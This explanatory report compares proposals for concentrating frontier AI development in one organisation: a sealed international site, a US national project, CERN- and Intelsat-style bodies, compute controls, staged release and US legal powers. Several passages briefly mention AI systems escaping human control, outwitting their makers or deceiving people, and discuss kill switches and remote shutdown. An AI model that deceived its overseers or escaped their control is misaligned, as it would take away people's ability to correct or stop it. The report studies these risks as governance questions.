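# Who should build advanced AI: secure single-site, national and international laboratories

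## What is to be controlled, and how the proposals differ

Competing companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems. Several researchers and policy groups want to move some or all of that work into an organisation controlled by one or more governments. Their designs range from a single sealed laboratory with a worldwide monopoly, through a national programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, to international bodies modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that set up a global satellite network. Others argue that companies should keep building these systems, with the state directing or supervising them.

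The systems to be controlled are frontier models, AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Most of the proposals also look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Definitions of AGI differ. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), a plan for a single world laboratory, cites a definition under which AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. A laboratory with a mandate to build AGI would meet the first definition well before the second. Superintelligence is more advanced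 than AGI under either definition, and means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. It might follow quickly if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up, a scenario that the literature calls an intelligence explosion.

### From chips to release

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute (the computing power that runs the algorithms over the data). Skilled people combine these inputs to design, train, enhance and then deploy a model, and an institution could step in at any of these stages.

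In the design stage, developers choose the model's general structure, such as the number of layers in its neural network, and the data it will learn from. In training, software feeds the network vast amounts of text, images and other material and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. These numbers, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. Training uses more compute than any other part of development and often runs on thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In enhancement, which follows training, the developer refines the model, for instance by training it further on people's ratings of its answers.

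Chips are the easiest item in this chain to control. They are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in their supply chain. Computation can be measured, and large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. An authority that wants to decide who may train a frontier model would therefore start with compute. The mechanisms Sastry and colleagues discuss include compulsory reports of large training runs, an international register of AI chips, and technical locks that let a risky run proceed only if several parties consent. They also note that compute is a flawed measure because algorithms improve and some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little of it.

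Hausenloy and colleagues want control to take effect before training ends. They argue that a system may gain capabilities rapidly during a run, so an audit of the finished model could come too late, and someone must have the power to abort the run.

A trained model's weights are a file. Anyone who copies it can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training. Custody of the weights is therefore separate from custody of the chips. Forethought proposes that, if the technology allows, an international project encrypt its weights and give each founding state a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

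A developer can also use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or do AI research. If an intelligence explosion happened, internal use for AI research would drive it, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that use.

Developers can release a model more or less widely. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade roundup, lists eight releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all with closed weights. Anthropic sold one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2, for general customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which had fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and went mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers,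 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model. Each company currently makes these choices for itself. A public body could make them instead and release a model to wider groups of users in stages, each conditional on tests.

### Who builds frontier models, and the worries behind the proposals

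Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November, including 12 in the last six weeks, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, in November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind it. Chinese companies follow the American leaders and compete partly on price. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to Qwen4-Max, while Anthropic charges $8 for Fable 5.2. The essay *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes frontier development as "confined mainly to two countries". In mid-2025, the philosopher Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no frontier project under a state or an international organisation,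 though a secret one might exist.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, group the dangers into four categories. AI systems might escape human control and pursue their own goals. Malicious or careless people might use AI to make biological weapons or cause other mass harm. Great powers might go to war over AI. A harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship, might become permanent. Two other concerns recur in the proposals because they make these outcomes more likely. The first is theft of a model's weights, which would give a dangerous model to people the developer never approved. The second is racing between developers. As Bostrom describes it, a leader with rivals close behind cannot pause to test safeguards without losing its lead to someone less scrupulous.

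No single institution is the best answer to all of these worries. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, rate a US national project as low in risk of misuse but high in risk of lost control, war and lasting tyranny. They rate the present light-touch regime high on lost control and misuse, and medium on war and lasting tyranny. These ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and someone less worried about loss of control would score the options differently. Still, the pattern explains much of the disagreement, because concentrating the work keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and small developers but also concentrates power.

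### Four questions that tell the models apart

A central project is any single organisation, national or international, that concentrates frontier AI development. Proposals differ in who owns the project, whether it has an exclusive right to do this work, where the work is done, and who gets access to the results.

An exclusive right is a legal monopoly on developing AI above a set threshold. The lower the threshold, the more of the industry the monopoly covers. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP for a single training run, and they expected to lower the figure as better algorithms got more capability from the same compute. Narrow systems below the threshold would stay legal.

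One entry in the table comes from outside the two leading countries, the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, can feasibly build frontier models together. Partners would share infrastructure and pool pre-training, the long first phase of training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary.

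| Model | As described by | Owner | Exclusive right | Where the work is done | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secure site | Hausenloy and colleagues | Treaty members | Yes, worldwide above a compute threshold | One guarded facility | All signatories, after safety checks |
| National project | Barnett and Scher | One government | Seeks control over AI development worldwide | One country | Whomever that government chooses |
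| Companies under state direction | Bostrom | Shareholders, including foreign ones | None, or a national licence for one firm | Company data centres, some abroad | Customers, within the host state's rules |
| "CERN for AI" | Bostrom | Member states jointly | Only if a separate treaty adds one | A joint international project | Members: a few allies or most of the world, depending on the version |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Forethought | States and investors, by equity | Yes, among members | Data centres across the founding states, half in the US | Members; restricted access for states that stop frontier training |
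| Bridge-powers partnership | Popa-Fabre and colleagues | Partner states | None | Shared infrastructure | Partner states and their industries |

The proposals' historical names can mislead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN, fit poorly because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or pure science. Bostrom observes that a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI would leave rivals free to build their own unless states added further measures. For example, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to the original Intelsat by setting up their own satellite system, Intersputnik.

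The owner of a project also need not do the engineering. Forethought's intergovernmental project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. A monopoly can also be privately owned. In one variant of Bostrom's scheme, the US government licenses a single company, open to investors from around the world, and outlaws its domestic competitors.

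### Building and inspecting

A "CERN for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" would do different jobs, though people often mention them together. CERN builds and runs machines for research. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check what states do with nuclear material. A similar agency for AI would set standards, visit data centres, examine other people's systems and perhaps license them, but it would not train models itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a review by Maas and Villalobos that found seven institutional models in the literature on international AI governance. One of these is the enforcement of standards or restrictions, and the IAEA is among its most frequent examples.

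*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates research, development and the spread of technology from rulemaking and enforcement. Its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy cutting-edge systems and distribute them. Its Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. States could give its certificates force by refusing AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

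Some of the confusion comes from the precedents themselves. The IAEA also keeps a bank of nuclear fuel, which Ho and colleagues offer as a precedent for the Collaborative, alongside the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed after the Second World War to hold dangerous technology itself. The CERN comparison is also used for different proposals. Ho and colleagues base an AI Safety Project on CERN, which would obtain models by agreement with leading developers and study how to make them reliable. Bostrom uses the same comparison for a project that develops advanced AI, so two people can both endorse a CERN for AI and disagree about whether it should build a frontier model.

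The proposals are also easy to confuse because many need both a builder and an inspector. Any builder with an exclusive right needs someone to check that nobody else is building. Hausenloy and colleagues would have signatories verify one another's enforcement of the ban on outside training, which they liken to some versions of an IAEA for AI. An inspector, however, does not need a builder. Barnett and Scher propose an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop frontier development everywhere, without first setting up a laboratory to carry on that development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several authors combine functions of the IAEA, CERN, the civil aviation body and others into hybrids. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats domestic regulation, an inspectorate, a non-proliferation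 treaty and a US-led allied public-private partnership as four separate institutions.

### Where the models part

The choice between these models turns on five questions:

- Can states detect and stop frontier training outside the project, as an exclusive right requires?
- Can the project protect its weights and research from capable spies, especially if its staff come from many countries?
- Would a central project slow the race between companies and between states, or give rivals a reason to speed up, and why would governments join it?
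- Who would direct an organisation that held the most capable AI in the world, and what could restrain them?
- Could a public body keep pace with companies when, as in November 2026, three of them bring out new flagships within ten days?

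## One secure site with the sole right to develop advanced AI

The most restrictive proposal would let only one organisation in the world develop advanced AI, and only inside a sealed facility. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, described such a place in a Financial Times essay of April 2023. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises the essay as an appeal to AI companies to slow down, cooperate and accept some government oversight. The essay's most radical idea was an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks where experts would build superintelligent systems. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and the builders could release a system for commercial use only after proving it safe.

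Hogarth sketched an institution of this kind, and six months later Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis worked out a similar one, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its four defining features are that it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

### How MAGIC would work

Only MAGIC could train models above a compute threshold, and member states would enforce this through cloud providers and chip export controls. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, adds a second, lower threshold. A company could train a model between the two thresholds if it convinced a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Below the lower threshold, developers would carry on as they do now.

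As part of its focus on safety, MAGIC would start from the largest existing models (GPT-4 in 2023) and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. It would first try to match existing capabilities with a provably safe system. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. A site founded in late 2026 would have to start from much stronger models, which companies already sell.

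Hausenloy and colleagues mention two candidate designs for safer AI. "Cognitive emulations" would imitate human-like reasoning so that their limits would be predictable. An "open agency" system would keep its model of the world separate from the parts that plan and act. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures, and that neither design could compete with an ordinary black-box model running on more compute. This "safety tax" is one reason for the monopoly, since customers in an open market would choose the stronger, less safe product.

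For security, the site would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. It acknowledges that a single centralised programme could slow safety research, because a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. Its fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would sacrifice some security and control.

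Every state could join the MAGIC treaty and share in the results, but only a small number of vetted scientists would see the most sensitive work. The first results would come from narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Scientific findings are easy to share, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later and could automate much of the economy, and the members would then have to divide very large profits. Hausenloy and colleagues say that the treaty should include a mechanism for this but do not design one.

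### Later versions

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from 2024, begins with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase creates international bodies to keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states. Scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control only in the last phase. The plan includes a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In an online discussion of the plan, one reader described its core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more concern for long-term stability.

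The plan would also restrict more ordinary AI development than MAGIC would. One of its conditions is that no AI may improve other AIs, though this applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by people writing code. Another reader replied that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today, because developers find their weights by optimisation. MAGIC's compute threshold would exempt most of those systems.

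The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, replaces the single site with a small number of monitored facilities, beginning with existing large data centres. An international organisation would coordinate efforts to concentrate most frontier compute there and supervise all AI research above a threshold, which would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The plan covers compute used to run models as well as to train them. MAGIC's ban applies only to training runs, so it would do little about a dangerous model that someone had already trained. The drawback of the wider scope is that it would also affect companies that use the same kind of hardware to serve their customers.

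The strategy also gives member states ways to stop the organisation. A large minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a facility remotely. Member states could also impose a pause on AI progress against the organisation's wishes. The facilities would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a state could destroy one with missiles without killing many people. The organisation could use its most advanced systems only for a few purposes, mainly to develop safe AI and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

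### The case for a single, sealed builder

Hausenloy and colleagues base their case for such a site on the claim that advanced AI is already dangerous during training, so they do not want to rely on audits of finished models. They compare advanced AI to biological weapons, which governments restrict before anyone makes them. They add that developers do not understand how current models work internally and often find unexpected capabilities in them.

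The next step in the argument is that each additional developer adds another chance of disaster. Neither MAGIC paper quantifies this, but if each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent with one developer and about 23 per cent with five.

This calculation overstates the monopoly's advantage in two ways. The leading companies use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and a flaw common to all their models would probably appear in the single site's models too. Risk also depends on how many dangerous systems people train, whoever trains them, so a monopoly that built five in a row would run the risk five times.

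A better reason to expect less danger from one builder is that *p* itself might fall. A laboratory without rivals can stop when a test goes badly, and can spend years on a safer design that would lose in the market. But development could also be slowed without a monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a rival plan in July 2026 under which several companies in several countries would keep building, while the United States and China agreed to a "verified slowdown". Development that might otherwise take a single year would stretch over many, perhaps a decade. If haste is the main source of danger, this plan addresses it and preserves some variety in research. However, it depends on every participating company keeping to the agreed pace, whereas MAGIC would only have to control its own.

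Finally, the single builder must be secure, because a monopoly does little good if thieves can copy its models or the models can escape. Hausenloy and colleagues extend this concern to the site's safety research. If MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a smaller black-box model, that would be progress on safety within the site, but someone outside could apply the same method to the largest existing model and get a far more powerful one. They therefore propose that the site vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. However, independent scientists could not check safety claims that rested on secret work.

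### How a model would leave the site

Hausenloy and colleagues want the site's systems to reach the world eventually, but they do not give a release schedule. Their paper and Miotti's, read together with later proposals, suggest four steps: use inside the site, tests by outsiders, access for a limited group, and general release. At each step, someone has to decide what the developers must show, who approves the move, and how to undo it.

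At first only the site's staff would use a model. A system must be provably safe at the current level of capability before MAGIC begins work on a stronger one. Miotti says that MAGIC researchers and world leaders would go ahead once they had "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety. He does not say which leaders would decide, what majority they would need, or what would happen if the scientists and the politicians disagreed. A decision to go ahead is easiest to reverse at this stage, because nobody outside holds the model and the site can halt the run or shut the system down.

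Using advanced AI internally for AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The Multi-Sovereign strategy's limits on internal use respond partly to this risk, but they still allow the organisation to use advanced AI to speed up the development of safe AI. This work is hard to separate from the research that would drive an explosion.

**Outside testers.** For company models between his two thresholds, Miotti wants government inspectors to audit the evidence. He suggests several things a developer might have to show:

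- that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions;
- that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative;
- that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000.

He calls these illustrations, and admits that AI experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety in this positive sense. His model is nuclear regulation, in which an operator must show that the risk from a reactor stays below a fixed limit. Engineers can estimate that risk from long experience of how valves, pumps and pipes fail, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

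Neither MAGIC paper says who would inspect MAGIC. Under Miotti's scheme, MAGIC would set the thresholds and certify the regulators, so it could be judging its own work by its own standard. An outside tester would also need the power to refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A site with the sole right to develop advanced AI could at least wait for its testers to finish, since no competitor would be about to overtake it.

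The next users would be a limited group, MAGIC's members. In the early years they would mostly receive results, such as the design of a drug, while the site kept the system that produced them. Someone would have to verify that each result posed no safety risk, but the paper does not say who. A published result also cannot be recalled, whereas access to a model is easier to withdraw if the model stays on the organisation's own machines. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would withdraw access to enforce its rules. States would run models for approved purposes on monitored compute, and a state that broke the rules would lose the most advanced models first, then all advanced models, and finally its general computing resources. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members.

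**General release.** Hogarth would let systems leave the island only once they were proven safe. Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal sets a lower and vaguer standard, allowing a move to general-purpose systems once someone has "deemed" earlier ones sufficiently safe. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some capabilities appear only after a million people have used a model. If he is right, tests inside a sealed site, or with a few thousand users, cannot prove that a system is safe. General release would always be partly an experiment, so being able to reverse it would matter a great deal.

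Miotti's answer is a "kill switch": regulators monitor for danger and alert the officials in charge, who order a halt to training or withdraw public access. They would rehearse this every few months and time the response. In one exercise, the government would ask OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. *A Narrow Path* also relies on the compute provider or developer to shut a model down. A reader pointed out that a company facing heavy losses might hesitate, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it unnecessarily.

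AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a flowchart for governing risky models, ends with a period of exclusive use followed by a new third-party audit. Possible outcomes include open-source release and a transfer of ownership to a national body or an international consortium, which would run the model safely. For a sealed site, only the transfer keeps general release reversible, because no one can shut down a model once its weights are public.

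### How companies held models back in 2026

Private developers already practise a form of staged release. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and has continued to give different customers different levels of access. In November, for example, it released Fable 5.2, a highly capable model with some uses blocked, to the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

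In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to relax those limits through a programme called Daybreak. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

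These releases show that a developer can sell a model widely while keeping some of its abilities for selected users, but they are weaker precedents for the decisions that MAGIC would have to make. Each company chose its own threshold, trusted customers and timetable, and Astra reached paying members of the public only days after it reached selected organisations. Miotti's 2023 complaint about company safety policies still applies: the company decides what level of risk is worth taking, and a model goes ahead unless tests show that it is dangerous, a burden of proof that MAGIC would reverse. However, none of the three companies published its weights, so each can still withdraw its model, which no public body could do after an open release.

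### Whether the ban can have an exception

The main objection to MAGIC starts from a premise its supporters share, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If so, an international laboratory does not know either, and guards and fences will not contain a system that can outwit its makers. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster, cutting the number of developers from five to one only reduces the overall risk from near certainty to 90 per cent.

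The exemption also makes the threshold hard to set. If it is low enough for the laboratory to cross safely, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects, but if it is high enough to mark real danger, the laboratory should not cross it either. A rule without exceptions is easier to defend in public, because no government has to explain why one favoured institution may take a risk that is intolerable when anyone else takes it.

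Several draft treaties take this stricter view. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on development above a threshold and does not mention an exempt consortium, although Miotti's policy paper of the same year does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a proposed agreement describes a ban on superintelligence that binds all signatories, with sanctions and ultimately military strikes against those who build it anyway. The full paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites documented misbehaviour by current models as evidence that today's training methods do not produce systems people could trust with such power. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* forbids each party to develop superintelligence "by any means".

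A defender of MAGIC can reply that the exemption permits research but does not require anyone to build superintelligence. The site would start at a level of capability that companies had already reached, and it would have to stop if it could not prove safety. Up to that starting level, a careful laboratory adds little danger. The defender can also argue that governments could set the threshold well below the point of disaster, because dozens of hurried developers need a wider safety margin than one patient team.

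Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If so, a ban buys a limited amount of time, and somebody should use it to learn how to build advanced AI safely. The Multi-Sovereign strategy adds that secret projects catch up when the leading developers stop, so a supervised organisation should keep developing safe systems and defences. This argument is awkward for a safety-first laboratory, because having to stay ahead of hidden rivals puts it back in a race and gives it a reason to overlook a bad test result.

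Supporters of a full ban also face the problem of how to end it. In comments on *New report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics complained that MIRI's agreement had no plan for ending the ban. One commenter replied that the agreement sets up an international body that can change the rules. That body might one day have to decide who may develop advanced AI and where, which MAGIC would decide at the start. But under MAGIC, a laboratory would already exist by then, with staff, a budget and an interest in continuing.

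The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would combine the two positions by confining very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory and prohibiting AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. The laboratory would have a monopoly, but the prohibition would also limit what it could build. This seems the most defensible form of the single site. Defenders of a single site have a good answer to the objection for capabilities that people already know how to manage. Beyond those, they have only the promise that MAGIC would stop without proof of safety, and Miotti concedes that experts do not know what such proof would look like.

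Miotti has since shifted his emphasis towards prohibition. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI, the campaign group he founded, has also proposed that national regulators license frontier developers and check their models before, during and after development.

### The missing political route

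Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether governments would accept the moratorium or what laws would enforce it. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries might first adopt national bans, which could then grow into a treaty. In 2023, Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of that November's AI Safety Summit in Britain, but they did not.

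The MAGIC paper cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as proof that states can give up a dangerous technology together. But the paper notes that industry had a safer substitute for those chemicals. Under MAGIC, governments would have to stop companies from building more powerful AI before anyone has shown that safer AI can be built.

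## A national government project

A single government could start building without waiting for a treaty. Two documents from 2024 argued that the United States, home to most of the leading companies, should do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, asked lawmakers to fund such a project.

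The first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive domains. It stressed partnerships with companies but did not set out an investment plan.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. He considers outright nationalisation of the companies possible but does not expect it. The Defense Department would deal with the companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's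 key officials. After the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it drew on its bombers to build the 707 airliner.

### Security and winning

Aschenbrenner makes one argument about security and another about winning. The two often appear together, but they rest on different premises and can support different policies.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. He expects China's intelligence service to make stealing model weights its top priority once the stakes are clear, and he thinks a private company probably could not prevent the theft. An adequate defence would involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside sealed government facilities and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. The state would also have to protect the data centres physically.

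*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND for part of this claim, that it may be impossible to keep model weights from well-resourced states without government help. But governments could help without taking control. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard data centres that companies still owned. The case for a single project also has to assume either that one site is easier to defend than several or that competing companies would refuse restrictions that slowed them down. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the threat of theft.

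Aschenbrenner also warned that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

The argument about winning concerns military power. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A project that pooled the best scientists and all available chips would widen the American lead. The government could then use part of that lead to solve safety problems, strengthen its defences and press other countries to accept a non-proliferation regime.

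The Commission's recommendation depends mainly on this second argument. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended it by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The politics also favoured a race over regulation. Axios (2025), which interviewed two other commissioners the following February, found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI companies much.

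The case for winning assumes that there is a serious rival, that the technology gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first, and that a merger would speed up the work. Critics have attacked the first assumption most directly. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race, and that a race would not be worth running. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the story of a race misrepresents China's AI priorities. It also notes that some of the story's promoters want government contracts or looser regulation, though others sincerely believe it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the urgency instead, arguing that Aschenbrenner's short timeline to AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

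Someone who accepts these criticisms can still accept the security argument, because a stolen model could be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group or a small state whether or not China is racing. The argument for racing, however, depends on security, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. The two arguments also conflict in practice, since vetting people and dividing up what they know slows research down. A secure project could also stop when a test went badly, whereas stopping would be much harder to justify in a programme "dedicated to racing". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* warns of a "Manhattan Trap", in which the race could bring about the conflict, loss of control and damage to democracy that its supporters hope to avoid.

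Aschenbrenner has two further reasons for wanting the state in charge. He thinks chief executives should not command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he trusts courts, Congress and the military's duty to refuse illegal orders more than any company's board. He also thinks competing companies would rush through an intelligence explosion, while a single project could delay a training run. He admits he is not confident the government would handle such decisions competently.

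### How a president could create one

The most likely legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it lets the president compel private companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities needed for it. A president could order Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to supply the project before other customers, and could order cloud companies to reserve their data centres for it. If the project took enough of the supply, nobody else could assemble a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. The project would then have something close to an exclusive right to train frontier models, although outside training would remain legal and the companies would keep their owners.

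The Commission proposed that the secretary of defense give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that carries out the Act. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any order without that rating.

The Act also has limits. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. AI chips might well meet these conditions. Researchers would be harder to secure, because the power to compel contracts does not cover employment contracts. Even if the project acquired the chips, the people who know how to use them could resign.

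Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow a de facto ban, but whether it would work in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Opponents could cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. They could add that Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, which would include the power to end private frontier development.

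The government could answer that Truman relied mainly on the general powers of his office, while a president using the Defense Production Act would have a statute that mentions materials, services and facilities. That argument is strong for new chips but weaker for data centres that companies have already built and filled, because an order to "allocate" one would look much like the seizure that the Court rejected in 1952. A new law would be a safer basis for a lasting project, and the president would need Congress to fund it in any case.

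Compensation would affect which method the government chose. If the government takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets, so a company could probably claim for its weights and algorithms as well as its buildings. A leading AI company's market value includes investors' hopes that it will build AGI, and the government would have to pay for this part of the value even if it took over the company because it thought private AGI too dangerous to allow.

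Redirecting chips would cost less. The government would pay the supplier for what it ordered, but the customer who lost a delivery might receive nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm had a profitable contract to buy steel plate when the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the firm because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI company that lost its place in the queue for chips would be in much the same position. It might have a better claim if the government barred it from using chips it already owned, since courts would then consider the company's losses, its reasonable expectations and the kind of action the government took.

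### A design for a cautious project

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission designed the organisation in detail. Hastings-Woodhouse did so in September 2025, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She asks how to reduce the danger if the United States centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

She announces four priorities for the project but gives only three. The project should continually assess how hard it is to align AI systems smarter than people, meaning to make them behave as intended. It should keep the option of giving up the race if it cannot build AGI safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how the United States could use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence or destroying its rivals' sovereignty. She concedes that this last aim may be impossible, in which case she would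 put diplomacy first.

Seven safety features follow from these priorities. Most adapt something that a government or a dangerous industry already does.

| Feature | What it would do | Model or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Bring warnings from technical staff to leaders quickly | The US government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence |
| Emergency protocols | Let staff stop a run, and require proof of safety at set points | The cord with which Toyota workers stop a production line |
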